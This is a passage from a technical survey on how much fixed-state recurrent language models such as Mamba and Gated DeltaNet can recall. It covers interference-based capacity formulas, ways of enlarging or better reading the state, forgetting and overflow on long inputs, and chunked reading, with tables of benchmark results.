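- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

The expression under the first square root is the strength of the right answer relative to the noise. The noise has variance aN_f/(ND) from the other facts, as in the estimate above, plus 1/D from the embedding, which can't represent every token perfectly even if the state holds only one fact. The subtracted √(2 ln V) again accounts for the highest-scoring wrong token.

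For a single query right after the list, a is 1. In MQAR it is about 5/4, because the layer keeps storing pairs during the queries. A quarter of the pairs of neighbouring tokens in the random filler happen to look like a key followed by a value, and by halfway through the queries these have added a quarter as many pairs as the original list contained.

With a vocabulary of 32,000, 1,000 facts, a = 1, and N small compared with the number of facts, half the queries succeed when ND/1,000 = 2 ln 32,000 ≈ 20.7, so ND is about 21,000. For 98% to succeed, the first square root has to be larger by about 2.05, which raises ND to about 44,000. That is 21 to 44 entries per fact, in the same range as the 32 to 36 that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured in linear attention. Both figures count only the entries that hold values. The simplified Mamba also stores the preceding token beside each value, and the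 read-out ignores that half, so the full state is twice as large.

The formula somewhat overestimates the highest score among the wrong answers. A more exact expression, which Koren and colleagues include in the derivation, gives 4.0 for this vocabulary instead of 4.6. The two state sizes would then be about 16,000 and 37,000.

The formula can also show what happens if the state stays at 21,000 entries and the text keeps adding facts:

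| Facts in the text | Chance that a query succeeds | Facts the model can recall, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | over 99% | 250 |
| 500 | 97% | 490 |
| 750 | 77% | 580 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 510 |
| 2,000 | 9% | 190 |
| 4,000 | 1% | 50 |

Beyond about 750 facts, each added fact reduces the total number the state can return, though there is no sharp cutoff. A state that has read 4,000 facts at equal strength can return fewer of them than one that read only 250. A key-value cache does not degrade this way because it stores facts separately instead of summing them.

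These are averages over random texts. If every overlap had the same sign, interference would grow in proportion to the number of facts, not its square root. Koren and colleagues also give a bound that guarantees recall in this worst case, but for the example here it requires about 28 billion entries, compared with a billion in the full table.

### How well the formula fits

Koren and colleagues trained models with hundreds of combinations of N and D. When they plotted accuracy against √(ND/(aN_f + N)), the results fell on a single curve close to the predicted one. This held for both single-query recall and MQAR. The fit was looser in larger tests, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and up to 1,000 facts. The curve still had the predicted shape, but accuracy fell faster than predicted as the vocabulary grew.

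Adding layers improves recall by enlarging the state. Koren and colleagues prove that Λ layers with keys of N numbers each can match one layer with keys of ΛN numbers. Every layer sees the original tokens through the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each layer compresses the keys differently, so their errors partly cancel when their answers are added. In the experiments, one layer with N = 12, two with N = 6, three with N = 4 and four with N = 3 all reached about 38% accuracy. Extra layers can't reduce the noise from the embedding, however, so D limits recall at any depth.

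The effect of using multiple heads depends on what they share. In Mamba-2, all heads use the same keys and queries, and each stores its own slice of the value, so in theory recall is exactly the same as with a single head. Designs in which the heads share a smaller value do worse. Giving each of M heads its own keys and queries can help, at best as much as making the keys M times longer, and it improved recall in the trained models. But the proof of that limit assumes that every head stores the complete value, which makes the state M times larger, so the gain in the proof comes more from the state's size than from how the state is divided.

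The theory covers only the simplified linear model. The full Mamba follows the same curve if a is set to about half its theoretical value, as though only half of the facts interfered, but Koren and colleagues fitted that value rather than deriving it. They also kept the best result from three to five training runs for each configuration, to test whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. Some runs failed completely at sizes where others succeeded. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a typical training run achieves.

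One check on language models used Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion weights that had not been trained on the task. The models read a list of random eight-letter keys paired with five-digit values, then had to complete one of the pairs. Every model's accuracy fell as the list grew. The largest model retained the most, but the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size. These results agree with the direction of the formula's predictions but don't test their numerical values.

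### Why the capacity is so far below the bit count

Koren and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any fixed-state model, which closely matches Zhou's limit on recalled pairs. If the state has S entries of b bits each, and the model answers correctly with probability 1 − δ, then

S b ≥ (1 − δ) N_f log₂(V/2) − 1

The V/2 appears because half the vocabulary serves as values. In both the bound and the recall formula, the required state grows in proportion to the number of facts and with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A fixed-state model can therefore reduce the state Mamba needs by at most a constant factor.

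The constant is large, though. For 1,000 facts at 98% accuracy, the bound requires about 13,700 bits, or roughly 860 entries at 16 bits each. The recall formula gives 44,000 entries, about fifty times as many. Using 32-bit numbers would not close the gap, because the errors come from interference between facts, not from rounding.

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, show that much of the gap comes from how the layer reads its state. They study a d × d matrix that has to return the right value for all n keys. The keys and values are random vectors, and the answer is the candidate with the highest score. When d² is below about 2n ln n, no such matrix exists, no matter how a model writes it or how precise its entries are. Above that threshold, they construct one that works.

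This is the same logarithm as before, and it arises because the correct answer must always outscore whichever wrong answer happens to score highest. At the threshold, each fact takes 2 ln n entries and carries log₂ n bits, so the state holds at most about 0.72 bits per entry. A 16-bit entry could hold 22 times as much if a decoder could use all its bits, but multiplying the state by a query and ranking the results can't do that.

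A plain sum of key-value products, as in linear attention, does worse than the best matrix. Barnfield and colleagues show that it retrieves all n facts correctly when d² exceeds 8n ln n, four times the threshold for the best matrix. In a long list of facts, noise lowers the scores of a few right answers about as much as it raises the best wrong scores, so the margin must be twice as wide, which requires a state four times as large. Their better construction stores most facts as a plain sum and uses a small reserved part of the matrix to correct the ones that come out wrong.

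A language model may not always need the right value to rank first, because later layers can choose among several candidates. Barnfield and colleagues analyze the case where it only has to rank near the top. Their formula gives about 8 matrix entries per fact to put the right value in the top 1% for nearly all keys, regardless of the number of facts. In a list of 32,000 values, the top 1% is still 320 candidates, so later layers would have to narrow the choice considerably.

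Older networks whose state is a single vector have similar limits. Frady and Kleyko (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated that such networks can hold about half a bit per neuron when they add items together. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) gives a capacity of one bit per neuron for a single item, which has no interference. Capacity drops to about 0.5 bits per neuron with two items and about 0.2 with many.

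### What forgetting does to old facts

A forget gate limits the noise by weakening everything already in the state. This alone doesn't change which answer is retrieved, because the gate shrinks the wanted value and the interference by the same factor. It affects retrieval once new facts are added at full strength, because they are then stronger than the older ones.

Suppose the gate multiplies the state by 0.999 before each new fact. However long the text is, the noise settles at the level that about 500 facts would cause without a gate. With 21,000 entries and the same vocabulary as before, the interference calculation gives a 97% chance of recalling the newest fact, 50% for one about 350 facts back, and under 2% for one 1,000 facts back. Without the gate, each of the 1,000 facts would have a 51% chance. The gate makes recall of the latest facts nearly certain but gives up the older half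 of the list. This helps with a text of 4,000 facts, but hurts if the question is about the beginning. A model can also learn to hold the factor close to 1 when there is nothing to forget. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's MQAR tests, gated models learned more slowly than ungated ones but ended up recalling similar numbers of pairs.

A delta-rule write leaves other facts intact when their keys are at right angles to the new key, but partly erases them when the keys overlap. For random keys of d numbers and write strength β, each write removes a fraction β/d of an old value on average. With d = 128 and full-strength writes (β = 1), about 37% of a value remains after 128 further facts. By comparison, a plain sum in the same head can carry 790 facts before recall falls to half. To keep older facts, the model has to write more weakly or learn keys that overlap less than random ones do.

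The delta rule's benefit is clearest when facts change. Schlag and colleagues tested this with 40 writes to 20 keys, so many keys received a new value partway through. The model had to return each key's latest value. Plain addition failed, and their version of the delta rule beat the other update rules they tried.

Koren and colleagues ran a similar test on their simplified Mamba, which has no delta rule and no gate. When each key appeared with three different values, a one-layer model answered correctly about a third of the time, because its state held all three values in roughly equal parts. A two-layer model solved the problem with the same update rule. Its first layer read the value stored for the key, and its second layer wrote the difference between the new value and the old one. This is the same correction the delta rule makes, but the model learned it from the task.

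## How much does a larger or better-managed fixed state help?

By the recall formula, a state with twice as many entries should hold about twice as many facts. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora et al., 2024) looked for this relationship across many kinds of language model and reported a trade-off between state size and recall. Its own model, Based, combines linear attention with attention over a sliding window of recent tokens. Lengthening the window or the linear-attention keys moves Based along the trade-off, from the small state of a recurrent model towards the recall of full attention.

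A larger matrix state requires more computation per token, and longer keys need larger weight matrices to produce them. In *Scaling up the State Size of RNN LLMs for Long-Context Scenarios*, Liu, Gao and Chen (2025) calculate that making the keys eight times as long in a model of 400 million weights would nearly double its size. Later designs try to avoid one or both of these increases while keeping a fixed-size state.

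### Longer keys from the same weights

Liu and colleagues keep the original key and query matrices. Each head computes its usual short key, then uses its own extra matrix to expand that key to E times its length. This takes far fewer weights than computing the long key directly, because the extra matrix takes only the short key as input. With eight heads and E = 8, the weights for keys and queries double instead of growing eightfold, and the 400-million-weight model grows to 454 million.

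They then split each stretched key into E pieces, called subheads. Every subhead writes the same value into its own slice of the state, with its own forget gate and write strength, and the layer sums the values read from the slices. The aim was to speed up the layer by making the pieces small enough to fit into a GPU's fast on-chip memory. With E = 8, training throughput on one GPU rose from about 9,600 to 15,700 tokens per second.

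Subheads also improved recall. The 400-million-weight Gated DeltaNet averaged 28.0 on three tests of recalling details from a document. With a state eight times as large, it averaged 37.4, but only 29.8 when Liu and colleagues removed the subheads. Most of the gain therefore came from forgetting at different rates in different parts of the state, which a large state with a single gate per head can't do.

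### Enlarging a model that is already trained

A large state slows training from the start, although most training text is too short to need one. *StateX* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead enlarges the state after the main training. It takes public versions of Gated Linear Attention and Mamba-2 with about 1.3 billion weights, changes a few layers, and trains for another 10 billion tokens on sequences of 64,000 tokens.

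Merging heads in Gated Linear Attention enlarges the state without adding to the weights that produce the keys and values. Four heads with keys and values of d numbers store four d × d matrices, or 4d² numbers. If the four keys are joined end to end into one long key, and the values likewise, the layer stores a single 4d × 4d matrix, or 16d² numbers. The additional entries pair one head's keys with another head's values, which separate heads don't do.

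Mamba-2's heads already share one key, so there is nothing to merge. Shen and colleagues lengthen that key from 128 to 512 numbers, which increases the model's total state from 25.0 to 37.4 million numbers and adds less than 1% to its weights.

Shen and colleagues expected the enlarged layers to do best if they kept their trained weights, but resetting the weights involved worked better. Perhaps the trained weights had already reached a solution that doesn't use the new entries. Resetting also limits how many layers can be enlarged, because each one has to relearn its function. Results were best with four enlarged layers and dropped sharply with too many.

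The table compares the enlarged models with unchanged ones that had the same extra training. The test for Gated Linear Attention hides a five-digit passkey in repeated sentences, while the Mamba-2 test is the harder S2 needle test.

| Input length (tokens) | Gated Linear Attention | With StateX | Mamba-2 | With StateX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 74% | 93% | 83% | 94% |
| 8,000 | 41% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
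| 16,000 | 13% | 34% | 30% | 32% |
| 32,000 | 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The larger state roughly doubles the length at which Gated Linear Attention can find the passkey, but accuracy still collapses beyond that length. On question-answering tasks of up to 2,000 tokens, scores rise only slightly, from 43.7 to 45.1 for Gated Linear Attention and from 49.5 to 50.1 for Mamba-2. Scores on common-sense questions barely change.

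### A second key

Sieberling and colleagues turn the matrix into a three-dimensional array. Besides the usual key k of d numbers, each token produces a second key k' of E numbers, and the layer adds the product of all three vectors to the state:

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t ⊗ k'_t ⊗ v_t

Here ⊗ is the outer product extended to three vectors, so each entry of the array is the product of one entry from each of k, k' and v. The array can be pictured as E separate matrices, with the second key k' setting how strongly the fact is written to each. During reading, a second query q' weights the matrices in the same way, so each stored value is returned with weight (q · k)(q' · k').

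Because the two overlaps multiply, a second key can separate facts whose first keys are similar. The first keys for the two people named Tim overlap by 0.6. If their second keys overlap by 0.2, the interference between them drops from 60% to 12%. The state can now hold d × E facts without interference instead of d, and the only new weights are those for the short second key and query.

To isolate the effect of capacity, Sieberling and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models without gates or the delta rule on MQAR. Up to E = 16, each doubling of E roughly doubled the number of pairs the models could recall, while the number of weights grew by only 8%.

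They also built full language models on Gated DeltaNet, giving each of the E matrices its own forget gate, and compared them with models that reached the same state size in other ways. With four times the original state, a 400-million-weight model with a second key scored 31.1 on a set of recall tasks, compared with 28.5 for one with fewer, larger heads, as in StateX. Models with longer values or several values per key scored about 27.5, partly because the extra weights left few for the feedforward network.

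A second key can also be added to an existing model. Sieberling and colleagues added one with E = 8 just before the final stage of training on longer texts. Recall in the 400-million-weight model rose from 26.2 to 29.7. A model that had the second key from the start reached 33.1.

### A very large state that each token barely touches

All of these layers still update their whole state for every token. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a layer that stores a long table of slots, each the length of a value. Each token writes to 64 slots per head and reads from another 64, so the amount of arithmetic per token stays the same however long the table gets.

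The layer has to find the 64 highest-scoring slots without scoring every slot. In the version with 1.4 billion weights, each head has 57,600 slots, arranged as a 240 × 240 grid. The layer computes a score for each row and each column, and a slot's score is the sum of its row and column scores. The 64 highest sums can only come from the 64 best rows and the 64 best columns, so the layer doesn't need to compute the other sums.

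Sparse Delta Memory applies the Gated DeltaNet update only to the chosen slots and leaves the others unchanged, so a fact fades only when a later token writes to the same slots. Its forget factor settles at an average of about 0.95. Applying that factor to the whole state at every token would leave under 1% of a fact after 100 tokens.

Cabannes and colleagues use Sparse Delta Memory in about a quarter of each model's layers. The other layers use attention over the last 128 tokens, so only the Sparse Delta Memory layers carry information from earlier tokens. For comparison, they trained otherwise identical models with Gated DeltaNet or full attention in place of Sparse Delta Memory.

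At 8 billion weights, the state has 7.96 billion numbers, about 3,600 times as many as with Gated DeltaNet. At two bytes per number, the state takes up around 16 gigabytes for every text the model is reading. A training step uses the same arithmetic as with Gated DeltaNet but takes 16% longer because the state is too big for fast on-chip memory. The model generates text faster than the full-attention version beyond about 32,000 tokens, and is 1.3 times as fast at 131,000 tokens.

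Some of the benefit comes from the table's initial contents rather than from remembering the input. Training sets these contents, so they can store general knowledge. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, the average over RULER's 13 tasks was 20.1 with Gated DeltaNet, 28.0 with an initially empty table and 31.4 with trained initial contents. Roughly 3 of the 11 points gained over Gated DeltaNet therefore came from the trained contents.

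Raven, which Afzal, Bick and colleagues published in 2026, belongs to the same family. Sieberling and colleagues describe it as one of several designs that keep a fixed set of memory slots and route over them. They argue that very large sparse states incur a large overhead from moving data in and out of memory. The size of this overhead seems to depend on the implementation. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the sparse model MoM trained at about half the speed of the StateX models and generated about 47 tokens per second, while the StateX models generated thousands.

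### A better read-out from the same numbers

Gated KalmaNet leaves the size alone and corrects for interference when it reads the state. Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *Gated KalmaNet*, keep the usual sum of key-value products and add a second matrix that records how the keys overlap:

H_t = γ_t H_(t-1) + k_t k_t^T

The factor γ_t is a forget gate that applies to both matrices. To answer a query q, the layer solves (H_t + λ_t I) x = q for x and then reads the state with x in place of q.

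Suppose the state holds value a under key (1, 0) and value b under key (0.6, 0.8), with nothing faded and λ set to zero. Plain linear attention answers the query (1, 0) with a + 0.6b. Gated KalmaNet solves for x = (1, −0.75). The dot product of x is 1 with the first key and 0 with the second, so the answer is exactly a.

Once there are more facts than numbers in the key, no x can cancel every overlap. The method then amounts to ridge regression, which finds the matrix that best reproduces all the stored values, with a penalty on large entries. Barnfield and colleagues found that the best possible matrix holds about four times as many facts as a plain sum, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain.

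In practice the correction is partial. Language models usually train with 16-bit numbers whose rounding error is close to 1%, and solving for x can greatly magnify that error when H is nearly singular. Peng and colleagues prevent this by making λ proportional to the size of H, which also weakens the correction. They solve the equation approximately with a few rounds of matrix-vector multiplication. The layer runs about as fast as a Gated DeltaNet layer with the same total state.

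The models have 2.8 billion weights. Gated KalmaNet beat the other recurrent models on MQAR at every size tested. It also beat them on FDA and SWDE, two tests of extracting labelled facts from documents. It scored 12.9 to Gated DeltaNet's 8.3 on FDA, and 51.0 to 44.3 on SWDE. The transformer scored 58.5 and 72.3, so the better read-out closed less than a tenth of the gap between Gated DeltaNet and the transformer on FDA, and about a quarter on SWDE.

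On inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the model beat the other recurrent models by at least 10% in relative terms on question answering over long or retrieved documents, but on RULER's synthetic recall tests it kept up only at 4,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that natural text, unlike random strings, gives the model clues about what is worth keeping. The forget gate may also be part of the explanation, because a better read-out can't recover a fact that has already faded from the state.

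### Do the gains slow down?

The table gives one result for each approach. State sizes are totals over all layers. "Before" is the same kind of model with its ordinary state, except for Gated KalmaNet, where it is Gated DeltaNet.

| Change | Weights | State (million numbers) | Recall test | Before | After | Transformer | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched keys, E = 8 | 1.5 to 1.7 billion | 12.6 to 101 | FDA, SWDE and SQuAD | 42.9 | 54.6 | 68.7 | Slower |
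| StateX on Gated Linear Attention | 1.4 billion | 12.6 to 18.9 | Passkey, up to 64,000 tokens | 26.0 | 42.2 | Not compared | 6% |
| Second key, E = 8 | 0.4 billion | 3.1 to 25 | Six recall tasks | 26.2 | 33.1 | 41.6 | 28–30% |
| Sparse Delta Memory | 8 billion | 2.2 to 7,960 | RULER average | 34.3 | 50.3 | 61.3 | 16% |
| Gated KalmaNet | 2.8 billion | Same size | FDA | 8.3 | 12.9 | 58.5 | About none |

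Scores are comparable only within a row. Gated DeltaNet scored 37.7 on FDA with 1.5 billion weights in Liu and colleagues' tests, but 8.3 with 2.8 billion weights in Peng and colleagues' tests, so differences in training and prompting can affect scores more than the state does.

Each doubling of the state still helps, but it also costs twice as much as the one before:

| State size | Stretched keys, 1.5 billion weights | Second key, 0.4 billion weights |
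|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9 | 26.2 |
| 2 times | 48.7 | 28.4 |
| 4 times | 51.2 | 31.1 |
| 8 times | 54.6 | 33.1 |

Liu and colleagues also measured the longest text in which a model could still find a 32-character identifier. This length grew far less than proportionally with state size, although they describe the growth as nearly linear. For Gated DeltaNet, it ranged from roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens across a 16-fold increase in state size, so it at most about doubled.

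The curve is even flatter for very large states. Cabannes and colleagues varied the table size in a model of about 0.8 billion weights. The RULER average was 20.2 with a state of 42 million numbers, 20.7 with 170 million, and 21.5 with 679 million. Gated DeltaNet scored 16.0 with a state of about 0.3 million numbers.

How a model addresses its state can matter as much as the state's size. In the 1.4-billion-weight model, Cabannes and colleagues split each slot's address into four parts instead of two. This let them use 16 heads instead of two with the same total state, and raised the average score on eight needle tests from 36.3 to 40.9. With 16 heads in both cases, switching from two-part to four-part addresses made the state 60 times larger with almost no change in the number of weights, and raised the score from 27.2 to 40.9.

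In the tiny MQAR models, by contrast, capacity grew in proportion to state size. Those tests fill the state with random pairs. Extra capacity helps less on a needle test, which requires very little.

### Does any fixed state match full attention on long inputs?

On some tasks, a model with a fixed-size state can outperform full attention. At 8 billion weights, Sparse Delta Memory averaged 74.9% on the S3 needle test over lengths from 4,000 to 131,000 tokens, while full attention averaged 70.1%. On S2, full attention was ahead, 89.4% to 71.5%. At 1.4 billion weights, the RULER averages were nearly equal, 31.4 and 32.6, but mostly because the full-attention baseline was weak. It scored only 64% on S1, the easiest test, so it had not learned to handle long inputs well.

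Better text prediction does not guarantee better recall. In Sieberling and colleagues' 400-million-weight models, the version with a second key and E = 8 predicted the next token of books better than a transformer, even 16,000 to 64,000 tokens in, although its state was no larger than the transformer's cache at about 4,000 tokens. The same model trailed the transformer by 8.5 points on recall.

The gap is widest when a text holds many similar facts. Liu and colleagues compared models with states of about the same size on a RULER test with several numbered needles. They matched the state to the average size of the transformer's cache while it reads the text, which is half the cache's final size. At 512 tokens, Gated DeltaNet scored 68% and the transformer scored 100%. At 2,048 tokens, with a state four times larger, Gated DeltaNet scored 21% and the transformer scored 99%.

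In the hardest RULER tests, the filler itself consists of needles. Sparse Delta Memory scored 4.7% on the version with numbers and full attention 58%. Cabannes and colleagues looked for the cause with a list of 200 key-value pairs in which they changed only the type of key:

| Type of key | Sparse Delta Memory | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct letters | 30% | 2% | 95% |
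| Distinct words | 19% | 8% | 90% |
| Numbers | 7% | 6% | 99% |
| Random identifiers | 3% | 3% | 99% |

Similar keys lead to the same slots, so their values get mixed. Writing to the same slots is also how the model replaces an old value with a new one, so it can't simply avoid the overlap. When a text changed a fact several times, Sparse Delta Memory returned the latest version in 47 of 48 trials.

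The rest of the gap more likely comes from how the layer finds and separates facts than from how many numbers it stores. Cabannes and colleagues attribute it to compressing a text of unlimited length into a limited state, but the sizes here don't support that. Full attention in this model stores about 34,600 numbers per token across the layers being compared, so the state of 7.96 billion numbers is as large as the cache for some 230,000 tokens. A list of 200 pairs takes perhaps 5,000 tokens, so its cache is about fifty times smaller than the state. Yet accuracy was at least 90% with full attention and at most 30% with the fixed state.

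Further training helps a good deal. Cabannes and colleagues trained all three 8-billion-parameter models for 400 more steps, mostly on the needles-among-needles test, using texts of up to 8,000 tokens. The table shows the models' accuracy on that test afterwards, including at lengths not used in the extra training.

| Length (tokens) | Sparse Delta Memory | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|
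| 8,000 | 92% | 48% | 99% |
| 32,000 | 30% | 2% | 87% |
| 128,000 | 2% | 0% | 27% |

Sparse Delta Memory did better than full attention on an easier test with a few needles in ordinary text, finding the right one 67% of the time at 128,000 tokens, compared with 51% for full attention. A large fixed state can therefore retain a few facts through a very long text at least as well as full attention, but it falls well behind when the text contains thousands of similar facts and any of them might be the answer.

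## What happens when a trained recurrent model reads more than it can hold?

Trained recurrent models start to lose details long before their input contains more bits than their state can hold. Jelassi and colleagues showed this in 2024, first with models they trained to copy random letters and then with public language models.

The copying test used transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million weights, and a smaller LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), all trained on strings of up to 50 letters. Every model learned to copy these strings perfectly. As the strings grew longer than 50 letters, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers got worse gradually. One transformer, with heads that attended only to short stretches of recent text, as in the theoretical construction, still copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

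A string of 55 random letters contains about 260 bits, so Mamba can't have run out of room in its state. More likely, it had learned a procedure that works only at the lengths it trained on. On strings of up to 300 letters, the best recurrent model needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers.

Jelassi and colleagues compared two families of public models, the Pythia transformers and Mamba, in sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. Both families were trained on the same text collection, and the Mamba models predicted it slightly better. In one test, the prompt contained a web passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to write the passage a third time. The smallest Pythia did this better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words, the largest Mamba got no 300-token passage right.

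Their phone-book test is closer to ordinary use. The model reads a list of made-up entries such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and must then give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba. Seventy ten-digit numbers contain about 2,300 bits, which would fit in fewer than 150 state entries of 16 bits each.

Newer and larger models show the same weakness. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), a transformer with 8 billion weights did the phone-book task almost perfectly up to 4,000 tokens, the length it trained on. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested that study's pure Mamba-2 model of the same size. Its accuracy fell steadily as the phone book grew, even though the prompt named the person before the list. *M²RNN* (2026) compared several recurrent designs trained on 4,000-token texts with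 a transformer on the RULER tests, and the transformer did much better than all of them.

### Full, or unable to forget?

A state can fail because it has no room left, or because it still holds old material that the model never learned to clear. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2024) separates these causes by varying the needed fact's position in the text. A working forget gate should let a model recall recent tokens from a text of any length and lose only older ones.

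The public Mamba-2 models were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and up to that length all but the smallest found a five-digit passkey almost perfectly. Beyond 16,000 tokens, models of every size did poorly or failed completely, even when the passkey came shortly before the question, because the earlier text interfered with what came after it.

Chen and colleagues then looked at how much the forget gates forget. In one layer of the 370-million-weight model, three of the eight heads they plotted kept more than 99.7% of the first token's strength after 8,000 tokens. This causes little trouble during training, because 8,000 tokens are usually not enough to overload the model's state. On longer inputs, the values in some heads suddenly became very large, mostly in a few entries.

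They also tested two ways to make the models forget without retraining them. The first multiplied every forget factor by 0.9999, so that a token 32,000 tokens back kept at most 4% of its strength. It also scaled each write to 75%. The second simulated a sliding window of, for example, the last 1,000 tokens. Mamba-2's state is a weighted sum, so the contribution of all earlier tokens is exactly the state from 1,000 tokens ago times the decay since then. Subtracting that leaves the state the model would have had if it had read only the last 1,000 tokens. Both methods improved next-token prediction on texts longer than the training length, though the first made it worse on short texts and neither can recover old facts.

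The cause seems to be training texts that are too short to fill the state. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 370 million weights from scratch on 512-token texts. As training went on, it got better at finding passkeys within 512 tokens and worse at finding them in longer texts. Training scores only predictions within those 512 tokens, so a model with a large state does best by keeping everything.

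They next searched for the shortest training length that teaches a model to forget. Their criterion was that the prediction error on a million-token input should never exceed twice the worst error within the training length. For models of up to 370 million weights, the threshold rose in a straight line with state size:

shortest training length ≈ 5.17n − 4.47

Here length is in thousands of tokens and n is the total state in millions of numbers. The longest text in which a model found the passkey at least 95% of the time instead grew exponentially with n, as 4.756 × (1.365ⁿ − 1) − 0.742. The table gives values from both formulas.

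| Weights | State (million numbers) | Shortest training length that teaches forgetting | Longest text with reliable passkey recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million | 2.4 | 8,000 tokens | 4,500 tokens |
| 130 million | 4.8 | 20,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
| 370 million | 12.9 | 62,000 tokens | 258,000 tokens |

The exponential curve is less impressive than it looks. The filler repeats, as in the S1 needle test, so a longer text adds almost nothing to remember. The curve also depends heavily on its last point, at 256,000 tokens, the longest input in the passkey test. The straight line is better supported, but its prediction for the 780-million-weight model is unconfirmed. It predicts a threshold of about 95,000 tokens, but the model still failed at training lengths below 128,000, and Chen and colleagues didn't have the computing resources to train it on anything longer.

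If the line holds, enlarging a state without lengthening the training texts may achieve little. Shen and colleagues enlarged the state of a Mamba-2 model to 37.4 million numbers, which by this line would need training texts of about 190,000 tokens. They used texts of 64,000 tokens, which may be one reason the larger state made no difference at 32,000 tokens.

Longer training texts take more compute to process and are hard to find. Chen and colleagues removed documents under 4,000 tokens, which made up 97.6% of their data, and joined separate documents to build longer sequences. Training on these joined sequences rewards a model much more for clearing its state than for retaining distant facts.

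With some newer update rules, the state can instead grow until it overflows. Gated DeltaNet-2 gives the erase step its own gate, which reweights each entry of the key. The layer uses the reweighted key to decide what to remove but removes it along the original key. Because the two directions differ, erasing can make the state larger. In *KDA+*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 64,000-token texts, and 3 of 8 runs from scratch crashed. When they replayed one crash, the state kept growing until it overflowed at token 52,736. Well before that, nearly all of its magnitude lay along a single direction, which leaves little room for separate facts. Erasing along the reweighted key as well prevents the growth. With that change and a modified write step, the average RULER score at 128,000 tokens rose by 6.8 points.

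### Reading in chunks

If a long text damages the state, one option is to avoid reading it in one go. Ben-Kish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs*, start by testing recall in Falcon-Mamba, a public model with 7 billion weights. They gave it between 15 and 160 random key-value pairs and padded every input to 1,200 tokens, so that only the number of pairs changed. Accuracy was slightly above 80% with few pairs, but at 160 the model could return only a handful.

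Ben-Kish and colleagues call this overflow. It happens when the model reads more than it has learned to store, which is far less than its state could hold. Each layer has a state of 65,536 numbers, and the recall formula from Koren and colleagues suggests that a single layer of that size could return more than 1,000 one-token facts.

The remedy needs no training. It splits the text into chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and puts the instructions before each chunk and the question after it. The model reads each chunk separately, starting from an empty state, and produces a probability for every possible first token of the answer. A program then picks the chunk with the most concentrated probabilities (the lowest entropy), and the model writes its answer from that chunk's state alone.

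A model can also be very confident that a chunk doesn't contain the answer. Ben-Kish and colleagues therefore prompt the model to reply "Error" in that case, and they discard the chunks that get this reply. For Falcon-Mamba on the longest question-answering texts, chunking alone raised the score from 16.9 to 27.0, and adding the filter raised it to 36.3. The newer Falcon3-Mamba did worse with the filter, so they left it out for that model.

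On LongBench, a collection of 16 long-text tasks, chunking improved the overall scores of four models by 14% to 51% in relative terms. Ben-Kish and colleagues tried three chunk sizes and reported results for the best one, which inflates the scores a little, though most tasks were not sensitive to chunk size.

The most revealing result comes from HotPotQA, whose questions are meant to require facts from more than one document. It also includes a version that picks a chunk at random:

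| Falcon-Mamba on HotPotQA | Under 4,000 words | 4,000 to 8,000 words | Over 8,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 36.4 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Random chunk | 35.5 | 23.0 | 27.6 |
| Most confident chunk | 39.7 | 37.1 | 35.2 |

On the longest texts, the model did better when it read a random 3,000-token chunk than when it read the whole text. Reading the rest hurt its performance more than the extra information helped. The model also can't have gained much from combining distant facts, or it would have done worse with a single chunk.

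This doesn't settle whether the state was full or the model had failed to forget, since starting each chunk from an empty state fixes both problems. The sizes of the gains hint that training length matters. Falcon3-Mamba, which had trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, gained the least, at 14%, while Falcon-Mamba, which had trained on up to 8,000, gained 28%. The two models differ in other ways too, so I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison alone.

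The results on LongBench v2, a harder test, are weaker than they first appear. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives 25%. Falcon3-Mamba scored 30.8% with chunking, against 27.0% to 30.2% for transformers of similar size and 53.7% for people. Falcon-Mamba rose from 2.8% to 27.7% on the shorter texts, largely because it had been giving invalid answers before.

With chunking, Falcon3-Mamba took 26.9 seconds instead of 36.2 at 128,000 tokens, because the chunks run in parallel, and peak memory rose only from 35.7 to 37.3 gigabytes. But the system keeps one state per chunk, 64 in this case, until it has chosen among them, so the total state grows with the text during reading. To answer a later question about a different part of the text, the system has to keep all those states or read the text again.

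Chunking works poorly when the answer is spread over several chunks. On 2WikiMQA, another test that needs two documents, Falcon-Mamba's score on mid-length texts fell from 31.0 to 25.3 with chunking. Falcon3-Mamba fell from 58 to 46 on mid-length versions of a classification task where the prompt contains many worked examples. A summary can't be based on one chunk, so Ben-Kish and colleagues had the model summarise every chunk and joined the results. On a task that required counting distinct passages in a long document, both Falcon models scored about 5% with chunking and 2% or less without it.

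### Reading twice

Splitting the text into chunks reduces how much the state has to hold at once, and giving the question first reduces how much of the text the model needs to keep. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) gets a similar effect by repeating the prompt, so that the model has already seen the question when it reads the text again.
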